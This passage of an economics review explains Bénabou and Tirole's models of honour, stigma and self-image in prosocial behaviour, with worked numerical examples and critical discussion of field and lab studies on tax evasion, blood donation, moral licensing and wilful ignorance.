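| 20 keen employees | +$2.00 | +$3.40 | +$1.40 |
| 30 moderate employees | $0 | −$0.60 | −$0.60 |
| 50 reluctant employees | $0 | −$1.40 | −$1.40 |

The moderate employees give in the lobby because abstaining there would cost them $1.40 in esteem, but they would rather have no audience. In a secret vote, 80 of the 100 employees would move the queue out of sight. Keeping the queue in the lobby costs the employees $60 in total. Esteem sums to zero across employees, so the whole $60 comes from 30 people who each bear a cost of $8 for an act they value at $6. The audience is still worth having if each extra donation is worth more than $2 to patients.

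Each new donor also takes esteem from the others. If one reluctant employee joined the 50 donors in the lobby, she would gain about $2.75 worth of esteem from her colleagues. The average v of donors would fall slightly, so each of the other 50 would lose about 5.5 cents' worth, or $2.75 in total. Bénabou and Tirole call this "reputation-stealing", and because of it they subtract a "reputation tax" from the ideal subsidy for good conduct.

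Gains and losses in esteem sum to zero only if payoffs are linear and generous people care as much about image as others do. If payoffs are concave, an audience costs more. In the earlier example, where a loss of esteem hurt twice as much as an equal gain pleased, the employees lost $70 in esteem. Adding this to the $60 raises the cost of each extra donation from $2 to $4.33.

Butera and colleagues found this kind of concave payoff, but the strength of the evidence varies across their experiments. Fries found two small coding errors that don't affect the paper's main conclusions. Correcting one makes the online payoffs more concave than reported. Someone one standard deviation above the average score now values another point about 39 percent less than someone with the average score does, compared with about 25 percent less in the published estimate. The estimated curve for Berkeley is also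 concave, but the true curve could easily be straight, and the estimate for Boston is slightly convex. The estimated concavity for gym members in the exercise experiment lies between those for the online and Berkeley groups.

The curvature also matters less than the score at which being seen is worth nothing. In the linear model, this should be the average score. Among the online participants it was well below average, so most people enjoyed being seen. Concavity cost them about ten cents each, less than the average participant gained, so esteem was still positive-sum. In Boston that score was far above average, so the typical student would have paid not to be seen, even though the payoffs were almost linear. The students may have overestimated how well their classmates would do, or disliked the attention whatever their own score.

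Recognising only a few people can be a misleading test of what would happen if an organisation recognised everyone. If recognition makes everyone work harder, the average rises, and a score that once looked impressive becomes ordinary. Butera and colleagues use a model of social signalling to account for this shift. They find that public recognition raises welfare, lowers it or makes no measurable difference, depending on the group.

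Economists usually judge whether something is good for people by whether they choose it. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) argue that this approach runs into fundamental difficulties when choosing itself brings guilt or pride. A household that gives $5 to a fundraiser at the door appears to prefer giving to keeping the money. But if the household would not have answered the door had it been warned, it would have preferred not to be asked. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier estimated that their fundraising campaigns left the households visited worse off on average, even though nobody had to give anything.

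## How honour and stigma create social norms

A household that refuses a fundraiser at the door looks meaner if few of its neighbours refuse than if many do. This effect is enough to create a social norm, even among people who have no wish to conform.

Bénabou and Tirole show this with the simpler version of their model, in which v is the only thing observers don't know about a person. The act is a yes-or-no choice with cost c and payment y, and everyone has the same image weight, μ.

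### The cutoff and the image gap

Everyone gets the same pay and the same image reward for acting, so the people who act are those with the highest v. The lowest v among them is the cutoff, v*. Let E⁺(v*) be the average v of people above the cutoff and E⁻(v*) the average v of people below it. Honour and stigma are the distances of these two averages from the population mean. Together they equal the distance between the averages, so the image gap is

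Δ(v*) = μ[E⁺(v*) − E⁻(v*)]

Someone exactly at the cutoff is indifferent between acting and abstaining. For her, the value of the act plus the image gap equals the net cost:

v* + Δ(v*) = c − y

When more people act, the cutoff falls, and so does the average v of both groups. Acting therefore earns less honour, and abstaining brings more stigma.

If stigma grows faster than honour shrinks, Δ rises and each person becomes more willing to act because others do, so choices are strategic complements. If honour shrinks faster, Δ falls and choices are strategic substitutes. Choices in the blood drive were substitutes, because the image gap fell from $2.80 to $2 as the voucher drew in reluctant donors.

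### One town, two possible norms

Suppose the residents of a town decide each year whether to join a river clean-up. The net cost of joining is 5, μ is 9, and v lies between 0 and 1.

If every value of v is equally common, people above the cutoff have an average v of (1 + v*)/2, and people below it have an average of v*/2. The difference is 1/2 wherever the cutoff is, so Δ is μ/2, or 4.5. The cutoff condition is then v* + 4.5 = 5, whose only solution is v* = 0.5, so half the town joins. A payment of 0.1 would lower the cutoff to 0.4 and raise turnout to 60 percent, just as it would if the image reward were a fixed bonus.

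Now suppose that generous residents are more common than ungenerous ones. Specifically, the density of v is 2v, which means that only a quarter of residents have a v below 0.5. The average v of people below the cutoff is now 2v*/3, and the image gap works out as

Δ(v*) = (2μ/3)/(1 + v*) = 6/(1 + v*)

The gap grows as the cutoff falls, so choices are complements. The cutoff condition, v* + 6/(1 + v*) = 5, has one solution between 0 and 1, at about 0.27. In two other equilibria, everyone makes the same choice.

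| | Everyone joins | Cutoff at 0.27 | Nobody joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who join | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| Average v of those who join | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1 (if anyone did) |
| Average v of those who abstain | 0 (if anyone did) | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Image gap, Δ | 6 | 4.73 | 3 |
| Value of joining to the resident at the cutoff | 0 + 6 = 6 | 0.27 + 4.73 = 5 | 1 + 3 = 4 |

When everyone joins, there are no abstainers to judge, so the equilibrium depends on what residents would think of someone who abstained. Bénabou and Tirole assume that observers would never think an abstainer more generous than the least generous person who acts, which here means a v of 0. Even a resident who puts no value on the clean-up then gains 6 by joining, which is more than the cost of 5. Full participation remains an equilibrium as long as residents would put a lone abstainer's v at no more than about 0.11.

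The equilibrium in which nobody joins holds even if residents would think well of a lone volunteer. If they took her for the most generous person in town, joining would still be worth only 4 to her, so she would stay at home.

The equilibrium at 0.27, where 93 percent join, is unstable. Suppose residents expect this year's turnout to match last year's. If turnout slips from 93 to 88 percent, staying at home becomes less shameful, so only 70 percent join the next year and nobody joins the year after. If turnout rises slightly above 93 percent, it keeps rising until everyone joins. A town where everyone joins can therefore recover only if fewer than about 7 percent of residents drop out in one year.

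Two towns with identical residents could thus have opposite customs. Residents of both towns want to seem as generous as possible, unlike people in Bernheim's 1994 model of conformity, who want to seem average. But staying at home suggests that a resident is unusually selfish where everyone else joins, and suggests nothing where nobody does. Bénabou and Tirole think attitudes to divorce, bankruptcy, not voting and minor tax evasion may vary between places and periods for this reason.

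Such a norm can leave everyone worse off. No resident values the clean-up at more than 1, and it costs each of them 5. When everyone joins, nobody gains esteem relative to the average, so each resident is at least 4 worse off than if nobody joined, before counting the benefit of a cleaner river.

Bénabou and Tirole cite a 1967 study by James Bryan and Mary Test as an example of people contributing more when others do. Motorists were more likely to help someone with a flat tyre if they had seen someone else doing so a few minutes earlier. Complementary choices could explain this. However, a passing motorist is anonymous to almost everyone, so driving on could damage little besides her opinion of herself. Seeing someone else help may instead have given her the idea of helping.

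The town example also depends on residents caring very strongly about their image. With μ at 9, seeming one point more generous is worth 9 to a resident, while being one point more generous raises the value of the clean-up to her by only 1. In the blood drive, μ was 0.5. With a density of 2v, there can be more than one equilibrium only if μ exceeds 1.5. Bénabou and Tirole prove that, for a broad class of distributions that includes the bell curve, there is only one equilibrium if μ is 1 or less.

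Less extreme image concerns also produce less extreme norms. If μ is 3 and the net cost is 1.9, the town can settle at full participation or at about 41 percent. (Bénabou and Tirole's text has partial participation as the higher of the two stable outcomes in such cases, but their formula makes it the lower.)

### Respectable, modal and admirable acts

Even when there is only one equilibrium, how strongly people respond to pay depends on whether their choices are complements or substitutes. The distribution of v determines whether they are complements or substitutes. Bénabou and Tirole state this result as a lemma and credit it to Ian Jewitt, to Harbaugh and Rasmusen, and to Adriani and Sonderegger.

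If the density of v rises throughout, so that generous people are the most common, Δ falls as the cutoff rises, and choices are complements. If the density falls throughout, Δ rises with the cutoff, and choices are substitutes. If the density has a single peak, Δ is U-shaped, so social pressure is strong when nearly everyone or hardly anyone acts, and weaker in between. If the density is also symmetric, pressure is weakest when exactly half the population acts.

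The reason is that people joining or leaving change the average of a small group more than that of a large one. If 97 percent of people act, the few who abstain have a very low v. When those with the highest v among them start to act, the average v of the remaining abstainers falls sharply, while the average of those who act barely changes, so stigma changes more than honour. When only 3 percent act, newcomers lower the average of a small, very generous group, so honour changes more.

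The pattern reverses in a polarised society, where most people care either a great deal about a cause or hardly at all. The density is then U-shaped, and pressure can be greatest when about half the population acts, because acting reveals which group a person belongs to.

Tirole and Bénabou regard a distribution of generosity with a single peak as the most natural case. They call an act *respectable* if all but the least generous people do it. Examples are not committing serious crimes and not mistreating one's children. An *admirable* act, such as giving a kidney to a stranger, is one that only the most generous do. A *modal* act is one that many people do and many don't, so neither choice reveals much about a person's generosity.

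To find how pay affects participation, raise y slightly in the cutoff condition. The cutoff then falls by this amount for each unit of pay:

s = 1/(1 + Δ′(v*))

Here Δ′ is the rate at which the image gap rises with the cutoff, and s is the social multiplier, which is above 1 when choices are complements and below 1 when they are substitutes. The table shows s when v follows a bell curve and μ is 0.5. Honour, stigma and Δ are in standard deviations of v.

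| Share who act | Honour | Stigma | Image gap, Δ | Social multiplier, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.07 | 2.27 | 1.17 | 1.59 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 1.75 | 0.97 | 1.37 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| 3% | 2.27 | 0.07 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Suppose a government offers people who act a payment worth a tenth of a standard deviation of v. If 90 percent already act, the payment would raise participation by 1.6 percentage points if the image gap stayed the same. But as more people join, the average v of those who still abstain falls, which puts more pressure on them to act, and the total rise is 2.2 points. If only 10 percent already act, the payment alone would add 1.9 points, but the newcomers make acting less distinctive, so the total rise is only 1.5 points.

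The multiplier measures only how much the image reward adds to or takes away from an incentive, so a large multiplier does not by itself mean that many people respond. The same payment would add 4.0 points if half the population acted, even though the multiplier there is 1, because many more people are close to the cutoff.

Fines for crime should therefore have a larger effect than the money alone would produce, and rewards for heroism a smaller one. Bénabou and Tirole also expect crime rates to vary more between places and periods than the frequency of equally rare heroic acts. The difference affects how large a subsidy a government should offer.

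Participation responds to a change in values in much the same way. If everyone's v rises by a given amount, as many more people act as would for a payment of that size. Social pressure is also stronger in a more varied population. If a community expels its worst members, for example, abstaining becomes less shameful, because observers no longer suspect an abstainer of being as bad as the people who left.

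### Excuses and unseen acts

People sometimes abstain because they are ill or didn't hear about the event. If observers can't check such excuses, an abstainer looks less selfish. Let δ be the chance that someone has a genuine excuse, v̄ the population mean and F the share of people below the cutoff. The average v of abstainers is then

[δv̄ + (1 − δ)F × E⁻(v*)] / [δ + (1 − δ)F]

In the town where generous residents are common, a 1 percent chance of having an excuse is enough to end the norm of joining. If everyone who could join did, only people with excuses would stay at home, and their average v would be 0.67, the same as everyone else's. Staying at home would then bring no stigma, so the least generous residents would stop joining. The image gap never becomes large enough to halt the decline, and the only remaining equilibrium is that nobody joins.

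Compulsion has the opposite effect. If some people are forced to act, acting earns less honour, while abstaining is as shameful as before. Suppose every value of v is equally common and one resident in five has to join. The image gap is still μ/2 when everyone joins, but it falls to 0.42μ when the cutoff is 0.5 and approaches zero when almost nobody joins voluntarily. So choices that were neither complements nor substitutes become complements. Proposition 7 of the 2006 paper shows more generally that compulsion makes it easier for a community to have more than one possible norm, and excuses make it harder.

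The same formulas apply when observers miss some of what people do. A good deed that may go unnoticed works like an excuse, because someone who seems to have abstained may have acted. A misdeed that may go undetected works like compulsion, because someone who seems to have behaved well may not have. Tax evasion often goes undetected, which is one reason to expect taxpayers' choices to be complements.

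### Norms in field data

In *Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion*, Besley, Jensen and Persson (2023) looked for such a norm in British local taxes. In 1990 Margaret Thatcher's government replaced a local property tax with a poll tax, which charged every adult in an area the same amount. Many people thought it unfair and refused to pay. A new property tax replaced it in 1993.

Besley and colleagues treat the poll tax as a temporary fall in people's intrinsic motivation to pay. They add a time lag to the model by making the image reward depend on how many people evaded tax the year before. Since nearly everyone in Britain normally pays, the model predicts that choices are complements and that evasion declined slowly and steadily after the poll tax ended. If people did not care about image, evasion should have returned to its old level immediately. If choices were substitutes, evasion should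 have swung above and below that level, because a year of heavy evasion would make paying more honourable and so lead to unusually little evasion the next year.

The data cover 346 councils in England and Wales from 1980 to 2009. Evasion averaged just under 3 percent of the tax due before the poll tax and 10 to 15 percent while it lasted. It was still 6.3 percent in the first two years after abolition, then fell gradually. Besley and colleagues also compared councils where evasion had risen most under the poll tax with the rest. The two groups had been alike in the 1980s, but evasion was significantly higher in the first group in every year from 1993 to 2002. They estimate that the episode cost councils between £3.9 billion and £5.5 billion in 2009 prices, about half of it after abolition.

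Besley and colleagues found no sign that the two groups of councils differed after 1993 in their tax bills or in how readily they took non-payers to court. Evasion of local business taxes was also similar in both, so the first group does not seem to have been worse at collecting taxes in general.

The slow decline rules out a simple model in which people respond only to this year's tax and penalties, but it is weaker evidence that concern for image was the reason. The test assumes that people's own willingness to pay recovered as soon as the poll tax ended, but anger at a council could easily outlast the tax that caused it. Residents may also have learned how little happens to people who don't pay, as parents in Haifa may have done when their day-care centre introduced a small fine. Records of court summonses measure what councils did, not what residents expected. Evasion also never reached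 50 percent in any council, so the data can't show whether choices become substitutes when compliance is rare.

A better test would compare places where a norm is strong with places where the same norm is weak. Jia and Persson (2019), in *Individual vs. Social Motives in Identity Choice*, found such a test in China. When a man from the Han majority marries a woman from an ethnic minority, the couple must choose one of their two ethnicities for each child, and the custom is to choose the father's. But minorities had more freedom under the one-child policy and received extra points in college entrance exams, so couples had a material reason to break the custom.

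Some fathers took pride in following it anyway. One wrote online that a police officer had advised him to register his child as a minority because of the exam points. He refused, saying he wanted the child's future to depend on ability.

Using census data on about 125,000 children of such couples, Jia and Persson found that the one-child policy raised the share registered as minorities by 7.8 percentage points, from about 41 percent. The model predicts a larger response where few couples had been breaking the custom, because following it was then a respectable act and the stigma of breaking it would fade quickly as more couples did so. As predicted, the share rose by 10.3 points in prefectures (administrative areas within a province) where at most half of such children born in 1970–74 had their mother's ethnicity, and by 3.1 points in the others.

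Jia and Persson sorted prefectures into four groups, from fewest to most couples breaking the custom, and found the largest response in the second group. This fits a bell curve with a social multiplier, since more couples are close to the cutoff near the middle of the curve. If the response varied only because fewer couples were left to switch where most already chose minority status, it should have been largest in the first group, where the custom was strongest.

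The larger response where the custom was strong would also fit a lopsided curve with no multiplier. To derive their predictions, Jia and Persson assume that the distribution of couples' attachment to the father's ethnicity leans to one side or is at least symmetric. If it leans, more couples are close to the cutoff in places where the custom is strong, and more of them would switch there even if nobody cared about image. With a symmetric bell curve, the multiplier could make one response three times the other, but only if image concerns were strong. μ would have to be about 1 even if the comparison were between places where 10 percent and 90 percent of couples broke the custom. A larger response where the custom was already weak would have contradicted the model. The study didn't find one, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from honour and stigma.

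Chen (2025), in *The deterrent effect of the death penalty?*, studied punishment in the British Army during the First World War. The army sentenced more than 3,000 soldiers to death for desertion and other offences but executed only about 12 percent of them. Some historians have called the choice of whom to execute a "pitiless lottery", and in a 2012 version of the paper Chen found that the pattern was consistent with chance. Chen could therefore compare how soon soldiers went absent from a division after an execution and after a reprieve. The records include 899 absences from four months in late 1916 and about 2,800 longer absences from the whole war.

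Executions did not strongly deter desertion overall, and when the executed soldier was Irish, desertion in his unit rose. Bénabou and Tirole cite this as evidence for their model. Irish soldiers identified less with the army, so the norm of staying at one's post would have been weaker among them, and the multiplier on any punishment would have been smaller.

But a smaller multiplier can't explain why desertion rose. When there is only one equilibrium, the multiplier is always positive, so a harsher punishment should reduce desertion at least a little. The multiplier probably wasn't much smaller for the Irish, either. About one in 300 Irish soldiers received a death sentence, compared with one in 2,000 British soldiers, but desertion severe enough to bring a death sentence was rare in both groups. Staying was a respectable act for both, so social pressure should have strengthened the deterrent.

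Chen attributes the rise to legitimacy. Many Irish soldiers already doubted the British command's right to their obedience, and the execution of a comrade made them resent the command more. In the model's terms, an execution both lowers v and raises the expected penalty for deserting, and desertion increases if the first effect is larger. This explanation is plausible, but the basic model holds v fixed when the punishment changes, so it could not have predicted the result.

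## Pride and guilt without an audience

A motorist who drives past a stranger with a flat tyre risks little except her good opinion of herself. Bénabou and Tirole quote Adam Smith's 1759 idea that people examine their own conduct as an "impartial spectator" would. Their 2006 model can represent this spectator without new terms, provided people forget their motives more easily than their acts.

Suppose a woman gives blood in March. By December she remembers that she gave and that there was a voucher, but not how much she wanted to help or how much she wanted the voucher. She has to judge her character from the same facts her colleagues had. The formula for the image reward therefore stays the same, but E(v_a | a, y) is now her own later estimate of her generosity, and x is the chance that she will remember the act but not the motive. She feels pride if the estimate is high and guilt if it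 is low, even if nobody else expected better of her.

The predictions about payment also apply here, so a voucher could backfire even in private. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews experiments on self-image, including a test of this prediction by Dubé and colleagues (2017), who texted offers of discounted cinema tickets to customers of a Chinese phone company. Larger discounts sold more tickets when the company promised no donation to charity. But when it promised a moderate donation for each ticket, sales first rose with the discount and then fell. In a follow-up survey about these moderate donations, fewer people cited feeling good about themselves as a reason to buy when the discount was larger. No friends or colleagues were watching, so the most likely explanation for the fall in sales is the customers' own opinion of themselves.

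### Telling yourself what you already know

It is hard to see how one person can be both the player who knows and the player who infers in a signalling game. A donor can't learn anything from her gift if she already knows how generous she is, but if she doesn't know, her generosity can't guide her choice, so the gift reveals nothing about it.

Bénabou and Tirole answer that the two parts are the same person at different times. The donor knows how she feels when she decides, but later she has forgotten this and knows only what she did. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec, who also wrote about self-signalling in 2003, instead divide the person at a single moment. The part of her that chooses responds to her true inclinations, while the part that judges sees only the choice. Their version explains why someone can feel proud immediately after a good deed, before she has had time to forget anything.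 The memory version can explain that pride only as pleasure at the prospect of remembering the deed.

The two answers differ on whether reminders matter. If people signal to themselves because they forget, they should have less reason to do so when they know that someone will remind them of what they once knew. Hong and colleagues (2019) tested this with 20 projects. Participants saw each project's chance of success and could spend money on it that had no effect on the outcome. Two weeks later, they said how much they would pay to continue each project. The experimenters had told some participants that they would then see only their earlier spending, and others that they would also see the chances of success.

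Many more people in the first group wasted money, and they wasted more on the better projects, apparently to leave themselves a message about which projects deserved persistence. Bodner and Prelec's version doesn't obviously explain why a reminder two weeks later would matter. However, these messages were about projects, and people may know their own morals better than they remember 20 percentages, so the result may not carry over to moral behavior.

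### The identity model

"Identity, Morals, and Taboos" (2011) builds on the memory version. Its main ingredients appear in an earlier paper by Bénabou and Tirole, "A Cognitive Theory of Identity, Dignity and Taboos" (2006). A person begins with a stock, A, of something connected to her identity, such as friends, professional achievements or past good deeds. The model then has three dates.

1. She has a feeling about how much she values this asset, v, which is either high or low. She then decides whether to invest in it. Investing costs her less if v is high, and it may add to the stock.
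2. With probability λ she still remembers the feeling. Otherwise she infers v from whether she invested. She also looks forward to the future, and this pleasure is s × A × her estimate of v, where s measures how much anticipation matters to her.
3. She receives the actual benefit, which is v times the final stock.

If investing leaves the stock unchanged, its image reward is

(1 − λ)sA[E(v | invests) − E(v | doesn't invest)].

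This has the same form as the image gap Δ, with (1 − λ)sA as the image weight. The reward disappears if she is certain to remember her motives. It also disappears if somebody forces her to invest, because her later self can learn nothing from an act she didn't choose.

Besides anticipation, people may value self-esteem for its own sake or because it helps them resist temptation.

Suppose Maya is deciding whether to visit an elderly neighbour every Saturday. If she later forgets her motives, being certain that she is caring is worth 20 points more to her than being certain that she isn't. She has a one-half chance of forgetting, so this difference is worth 10 points when she decides. Visiting itself, including any enjoyment, leaves her two points worse off if she is caring and five points worse off if she isn't. The table shows how her behaviour depends on her prior confidence, which is the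 probability she would assign to being caring if she didn't remember this decision.

| Prior confidence | If she is caring | If she isn't | Overall chance that she visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | visits | visits 11% of the time | 20% |
| 30% | visits | visits 43% of the time | 60% |
| 60% | visits | visits | 100% |
| 90% | stays at home | stays at home | 0% |

When she is 30 percent confident that she is caring, a visit would prove it if uncaring people never visited. But an uncaring person would gain 10 points from that proof and lose only five by visiting. Uncaring people therefore visit often enough that a visit raises confidence only to 50 percent, where the gain exactly offsets the five points they lose. At 60 percent, both types visit, so a visit proves nothing, but staying at home would reduce her confidence to zero. At 90 percent, a visit could raise her confidence by at most 10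 percentage points, which isn't worth the trouble even if she is caring.

These results assume that a lone visit signals caring and a lone absence signals not caring. At 90 percent, both types visiting is also an equilibrium, but both would be better off staying at home, so the table assumes they do.

### Threats, cleansing and licence

Effort is therefore greatest when people are moderately sure of themselves. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain why adolescents, immigrants and new converts often work hardest at proving who they are. The same news can also have opposite effects on two people, depending on how sure of themselves they already are.

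If Maya's confidence falls from 90 to 60 percent, she starts visiting to repair her opinion of herself. If it falls from 30 to 10 percent, she visits less, because she has less of a good opinion to protect. Psychologists have found both kinds of response. Carlsmith and Gross found in 1969 that people who believe they have harmed someone become more willing to do a good deed. But people who freely agree to a small favour also become more likely to agree to a large one, which is known as the foot-in-the-door effect. In the model, the first response comes from people protecting a strong moral identity, and the second from people building up a weak one.

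The curve also predicts moral licensing, in which a good deed makes people feel free to behave worse. If a good deed raises Maya's confidence from 60 to 90 percent, she feels free to stay at home. Moral cleansing is the reverse: people make up for bad behaviour by doing good. Bénabou and Henkel describe evidence for both.

- In a series of 16 dictator games, Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2011) found that people gave less after a generous round and more after a selfish one.
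- Ploner and Regner (2013) let people roll a die, sometimes in private, to determine how much money they could later share. Those who cheated to get more were then more generous with it.
- List and Momeni (2021) told some of more than 1,500 workers that their employer was giving 5 percent of its wage bill to charity on their behalf. These workers shirked and cheated more.

Each result has another possible explanation. Someone who wants to give away a fixed total will also give less after a generous round, and workers may have thought the charity's money should have gone to them.

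These results are also hard to use as support for the model because its curve rises and then falls, so it can fit either more or less good behaviour after a good deed. To test the model, a researcher would have to measure people's confidence in their own morals first, then check whether the confident ones relax and the doubtful ones try harder. Bénabou and Henkel list individual measures of this kind among what the field still needs.

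### Commitments, taboos and do-gooders

The stock A multiplies the image reward, so people with more invested in an identity have more reason to defend it. If Maya's friendship with her neighbour becomes twice as deep, Maya's being sure that she cares is worth 20 points instead of 10. At a prior confidence of 30 percent, she now always visits. If the visits deepen the friendship, the image reward grows again. Bénabou and Tirole call this escalating commitment, and use it to explain why people keep investing in a career or a cause after the returns have become very small.

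Escalation can make people worse off. At a confidence of 85 percent, Maya stays at home as long as certainty is worth less than about 13.3 points to her. If her stock grows just enough to push that value past 13.3, she starts visiting whether she is caring or not. She loses 2.45 points on average by visiting, and the tiny increase in her stock brings almost no benefit. Her confidence doesn't rise, because her later self knows that she would have visited even if she weren't caring. More generally, people who reason correctly can't raise their average opinion of themselves by self-signalling, so investing only for that purpose is wasteful. Investing can be worthwhile if the person lacks willpower and a stronger sense of identity helps her persevere.

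**Taboos** arise when merely considering a trade reveals something bad about a person. Suppose a newspaper might pay for a friend's secret. A loyal person would never sell, so knowing the price is no use to her. A disloyal person would gain 20 points by selling if the price were high, which has a one in five chance, so learning the price is worth four points to her. But asking would show her that she is disloyal. If she starts out 60 percent confident that she is loyal, and being sure of it is worth 10 points, she would lose six points by asking, so she doesn't ask. At 30 percent confidence, she would lose only three points by asking if nobody else asked, so disloyal people would sometimes ask.

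This could explain why people find it offensive to put a price on friendship, a vote or a child, even when nobody proposes to sell. Although they can always decline an offer, they would lose something just by thinking about it.

Negotiations can fail for a similar reason. When a marriage or a firm does badly, both partners will later remember the poor result more clearly than who was to blame. Accepting a small share would then look like an admission of fault. Each may refuse a deal that would leave both better off, because rejecting an insulting offer helps them believe they deserved more.

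The 2011 paper also predicts hostility to people who do more good than others. Suppose Maya was 60 percent confident that she cares, but then stayed at home. She thinks there was an even chance that visiting was impractical, in which case a caring person would have stayed home too. This excuse leaves her 43 percent confident that she cares. If a friend in the same position visited without difficulty, Maya loses the excuse and her confidence falls to zero. That would lower her utility by 4.3 points, so she has reason to avoid the friend or find fault with her.

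Wrongdoers can be a threat too, if they resemble the people they offend. When someone abandons a religion, members with a similar background have reason to doubt their own faith. Outsiders who never shared that faith give them much less reason to doubt it. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that this is why groups punish apostates and heretics most harshly.

### Choosing not to know

People can also protect their opinion of themselves by not finding out what their choices do to others. Dana, Weber and Kuang, in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2006), studied this in a game where one player chose between option A, which paid her $6, and option B, which paid her $5. In one version, the other player got $1 under A and $5 under B. When players knew this, 74 percent chose B, giving up a dollar of their own.

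Other players knew only that there was an even chance that these last two amounts were the other way round. They could find out for free by clicking a button. Only 56 percent clicked, and almost nine in ten of those who didn't click chose A. Someone willing to give up $1 so that another person gains $4 should always click. But a player who stays ignorant has a good excuse for choosing A, because either option then gives the other player $3 on average.

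This excuse should be weak if the player's later self reasons correctly, since choosing ignorance itself reflects badly on her. Grossman and van der Weele (2017), in *Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, show that it can still work if ignorance reflects less badly on her than knowingly acting selfishly. Suppose a player's self-image will be worth seven points to her if she looks and then does the kind thing, four if she stays ignorant, and zero if she looks and then takes $6 at the other player's expense. She loses 6.5 points by giving up the dollar. If she looks and finds a conflict, she will still give it up, because that leaves her with 0.5 points rather than zero. If she finds no conflict, she gets the full seven. Looking is therefore worth 3.75 points on average, so she prefers ignorance. A more generous player, who loses only five points by giving up the dollar, gets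 4.5 on average from looking, so she looks.

A 2013 version of *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas* reports experiments in which many people looked at the other player's payoffs after making their decision. This fits the model, because information that arrives after the choice can't show what a player would have done if she had known. It is hard to explain if players avoid the information because they find it boring.

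Only 32 people were given the button in the original experiment, but later work supports its main finding. According to Bénabou and Henkel, a 2023 meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues found that 40 percent of 6,531 participants in 22 studies avoided the information. Larson and Capra (2009) found that 53 percent avoided it even when the experimenters couldn't link choices to individuals, so fear of the experimenter's opinion is unlikely to be the main reason.

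The share of this avoidance that comes from self-image is much smaller. Exley and Kessler (2023) repeated the game but gave the first player's money to a third person, so that the choice no longer revealed whether she was selfish. Avoidance fell by only 19 to 34 percent, and they attribute this part to self-image. Applied to the average in the meta-analysis, this would be about 8 to 14 people in every 100. Many of the other people who avoided the information may have been inattentive or confused. Koppel and colleagues (2025) found that 22 percent of participants misunderstood important features of a simple dictator game.

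Even people who prefer ignorance don't seem to value it highly. Serra-Garcia and Szech (2022) gave participants an envelope that was equally likely to be empty or to contain a $10 donation, and let them exchange it for about $2.50 for themselves. Slightly less than half left the envelope closed when opening it was free, compared with about 30 percent when leaving it closed cost 10 cents and about 70 percent when opening it cost 10 cents. Grossman (2014) found that avoidance almost vanished when people had to choose ignorance actively instead of getting it by default. An active choice is harder to excuse later, but it also requires people to pay attention, so this result fits both explanations.

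In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Vu suggests that moral appeals may encourage ignorance by threatening people's self-image. If so, a charity might do better to make donating the default than to make people feel guilty. Researchers haven't yet tested this systematically.

### Memory, mirrors and reminders

The model requires people to forget why they acted. Experiments suggest that they also misremember what they did, in their own favor. Carlson and colleagues (2020) found that people remembered giving more in dictator games than they had. This bias disappeared when a computer had made the choices. In the model, people allow for their own tendency to forget, so their beliefs are right on average. If people instead take flattering memories at face value, their average opinion of themselves can rise, which weakens the conclusion that self-signalling is always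 wasteful when people have no willpower problem.

Florian Zimmermann (2020) found a similar pattern with intelligence tests. Immediately after people learned how they ranked, good and bad news changed their beliefs about equally. A month later, the bad news had almost no effect. But when Zimmermann unexpectedly offered ten times as much money for an accurate answer, people gave more weight to the bad news. They had evidently kept some memory of it but needed a reason to retrieve it.

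Experiments that try to make people more aware of themselves have had mixed results. Armin Falk (2021) let participants earn money by allowing someone else to receive a painful but harmless electric shock. Participants were less likely to take the money if they could see themselves in a mirror or on a live video feed. A camera may make people feel that somebody else is watching, but that explanation is less plausible for a mirror.

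Van der Weele and von Siemens (2020) tried to strengthen memory instead. After deciding whether to donate, people received a bracelet. Some could earn a bonus by returning two weeks later with the bracelet intact, while others only had to return. If people expected the bracelet to remind them of their decision, the first group should have given more, but the difference was not significant. The reminder may not have helped much because people can change their minds about what an act means. In a second experiment, people who learned that they had done badly in a push-up contest later played down how much push-ups reveal about fitness.

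Grossman (2015) also found no clear effect when a dictator's choice had only a one in three chance of counting. Giving then cost less on average, but the choice should still have revealed something about the dictator, so dictators should have given more. They gave only slightly more, and the difference could have been due to chance.

### Separating self-image from other motives

Keeping a choice private removes the influence of other people's opinions, but it doesn't prove that self-image explains the behavior that remains. Bursztyn and colleagues (2020) offered Pakistani men about a fifth of a day's wage to anonymously tick a box thanking the American government. Between a quarter and a third refused. Fewer refused when their answers were public, so the men who refused in private weren't trying to impress anyone. But they may have disliked thanking that government. That would be a fixed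 taste, like u_a, and need not involve any inference about themselves.

A better method is to change what an act reveals without changing the act. Henkel and Zimpelmann (2025) did this with investments. They showed participants how much ten randomly chosen stockholders and ten randomly chosen other people had given to charity, so the comparison varied by chance. The less generous the stockholders seemed, the less willing participants were to buy stocks. Other people's donations carry no information about a stock's return, so a fixed taste for investing can't explain this. Participants might have guessed what the researchers wanted, but the information still affected their attitudes to stocks in a later survey designed to look unrelated.

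Evidence on how self-image compares with social image is scarce outside such experiments. Bottan and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of Americans to make hypothetical choices about income and status, and estimated that people value self-image at most 19 percent as much as social image. Bénabou and Henkel think the design may understate how much people value self-image. For example, people could improve their relative position only by making other citizens poorer, which many would dislike for other reasons.

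Wolff (2025), in *Self-Image, Self-Signaling, and the Socially Adapted Mind*, questions whether people care about self-image at all. On this account, people learn to protect their reputation in everyday life, where others usually find out what they did, and the habit persists in laboratories where nobody can. Stronger guarantees of anonymity can't show whether this is right, because a habit could survive them. The bracelet's failure to increase donations is easy to reconcile with Wolff's account, but the project experiment is harder, because a habit of guarding one's reputation gives no reason to spend more when one will later have forgotten the odds.

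## Setting incentives and laws when people care about image

The standard rule for subsidies, credited to Arthur Pigou, is to pay people the value of what their good deeds do for others, so a deed that brings others $50 of benefit should earn $50. Without the subsidy, a person may ignore that benefit when deciding whether to act. With it, she will act whenever the deed is worth its cost to society. But people who care about their image already have an extra reason to act, and in "Laws and Norms" Bénabou and Tirole work out how much lower the subsidy should be for them.

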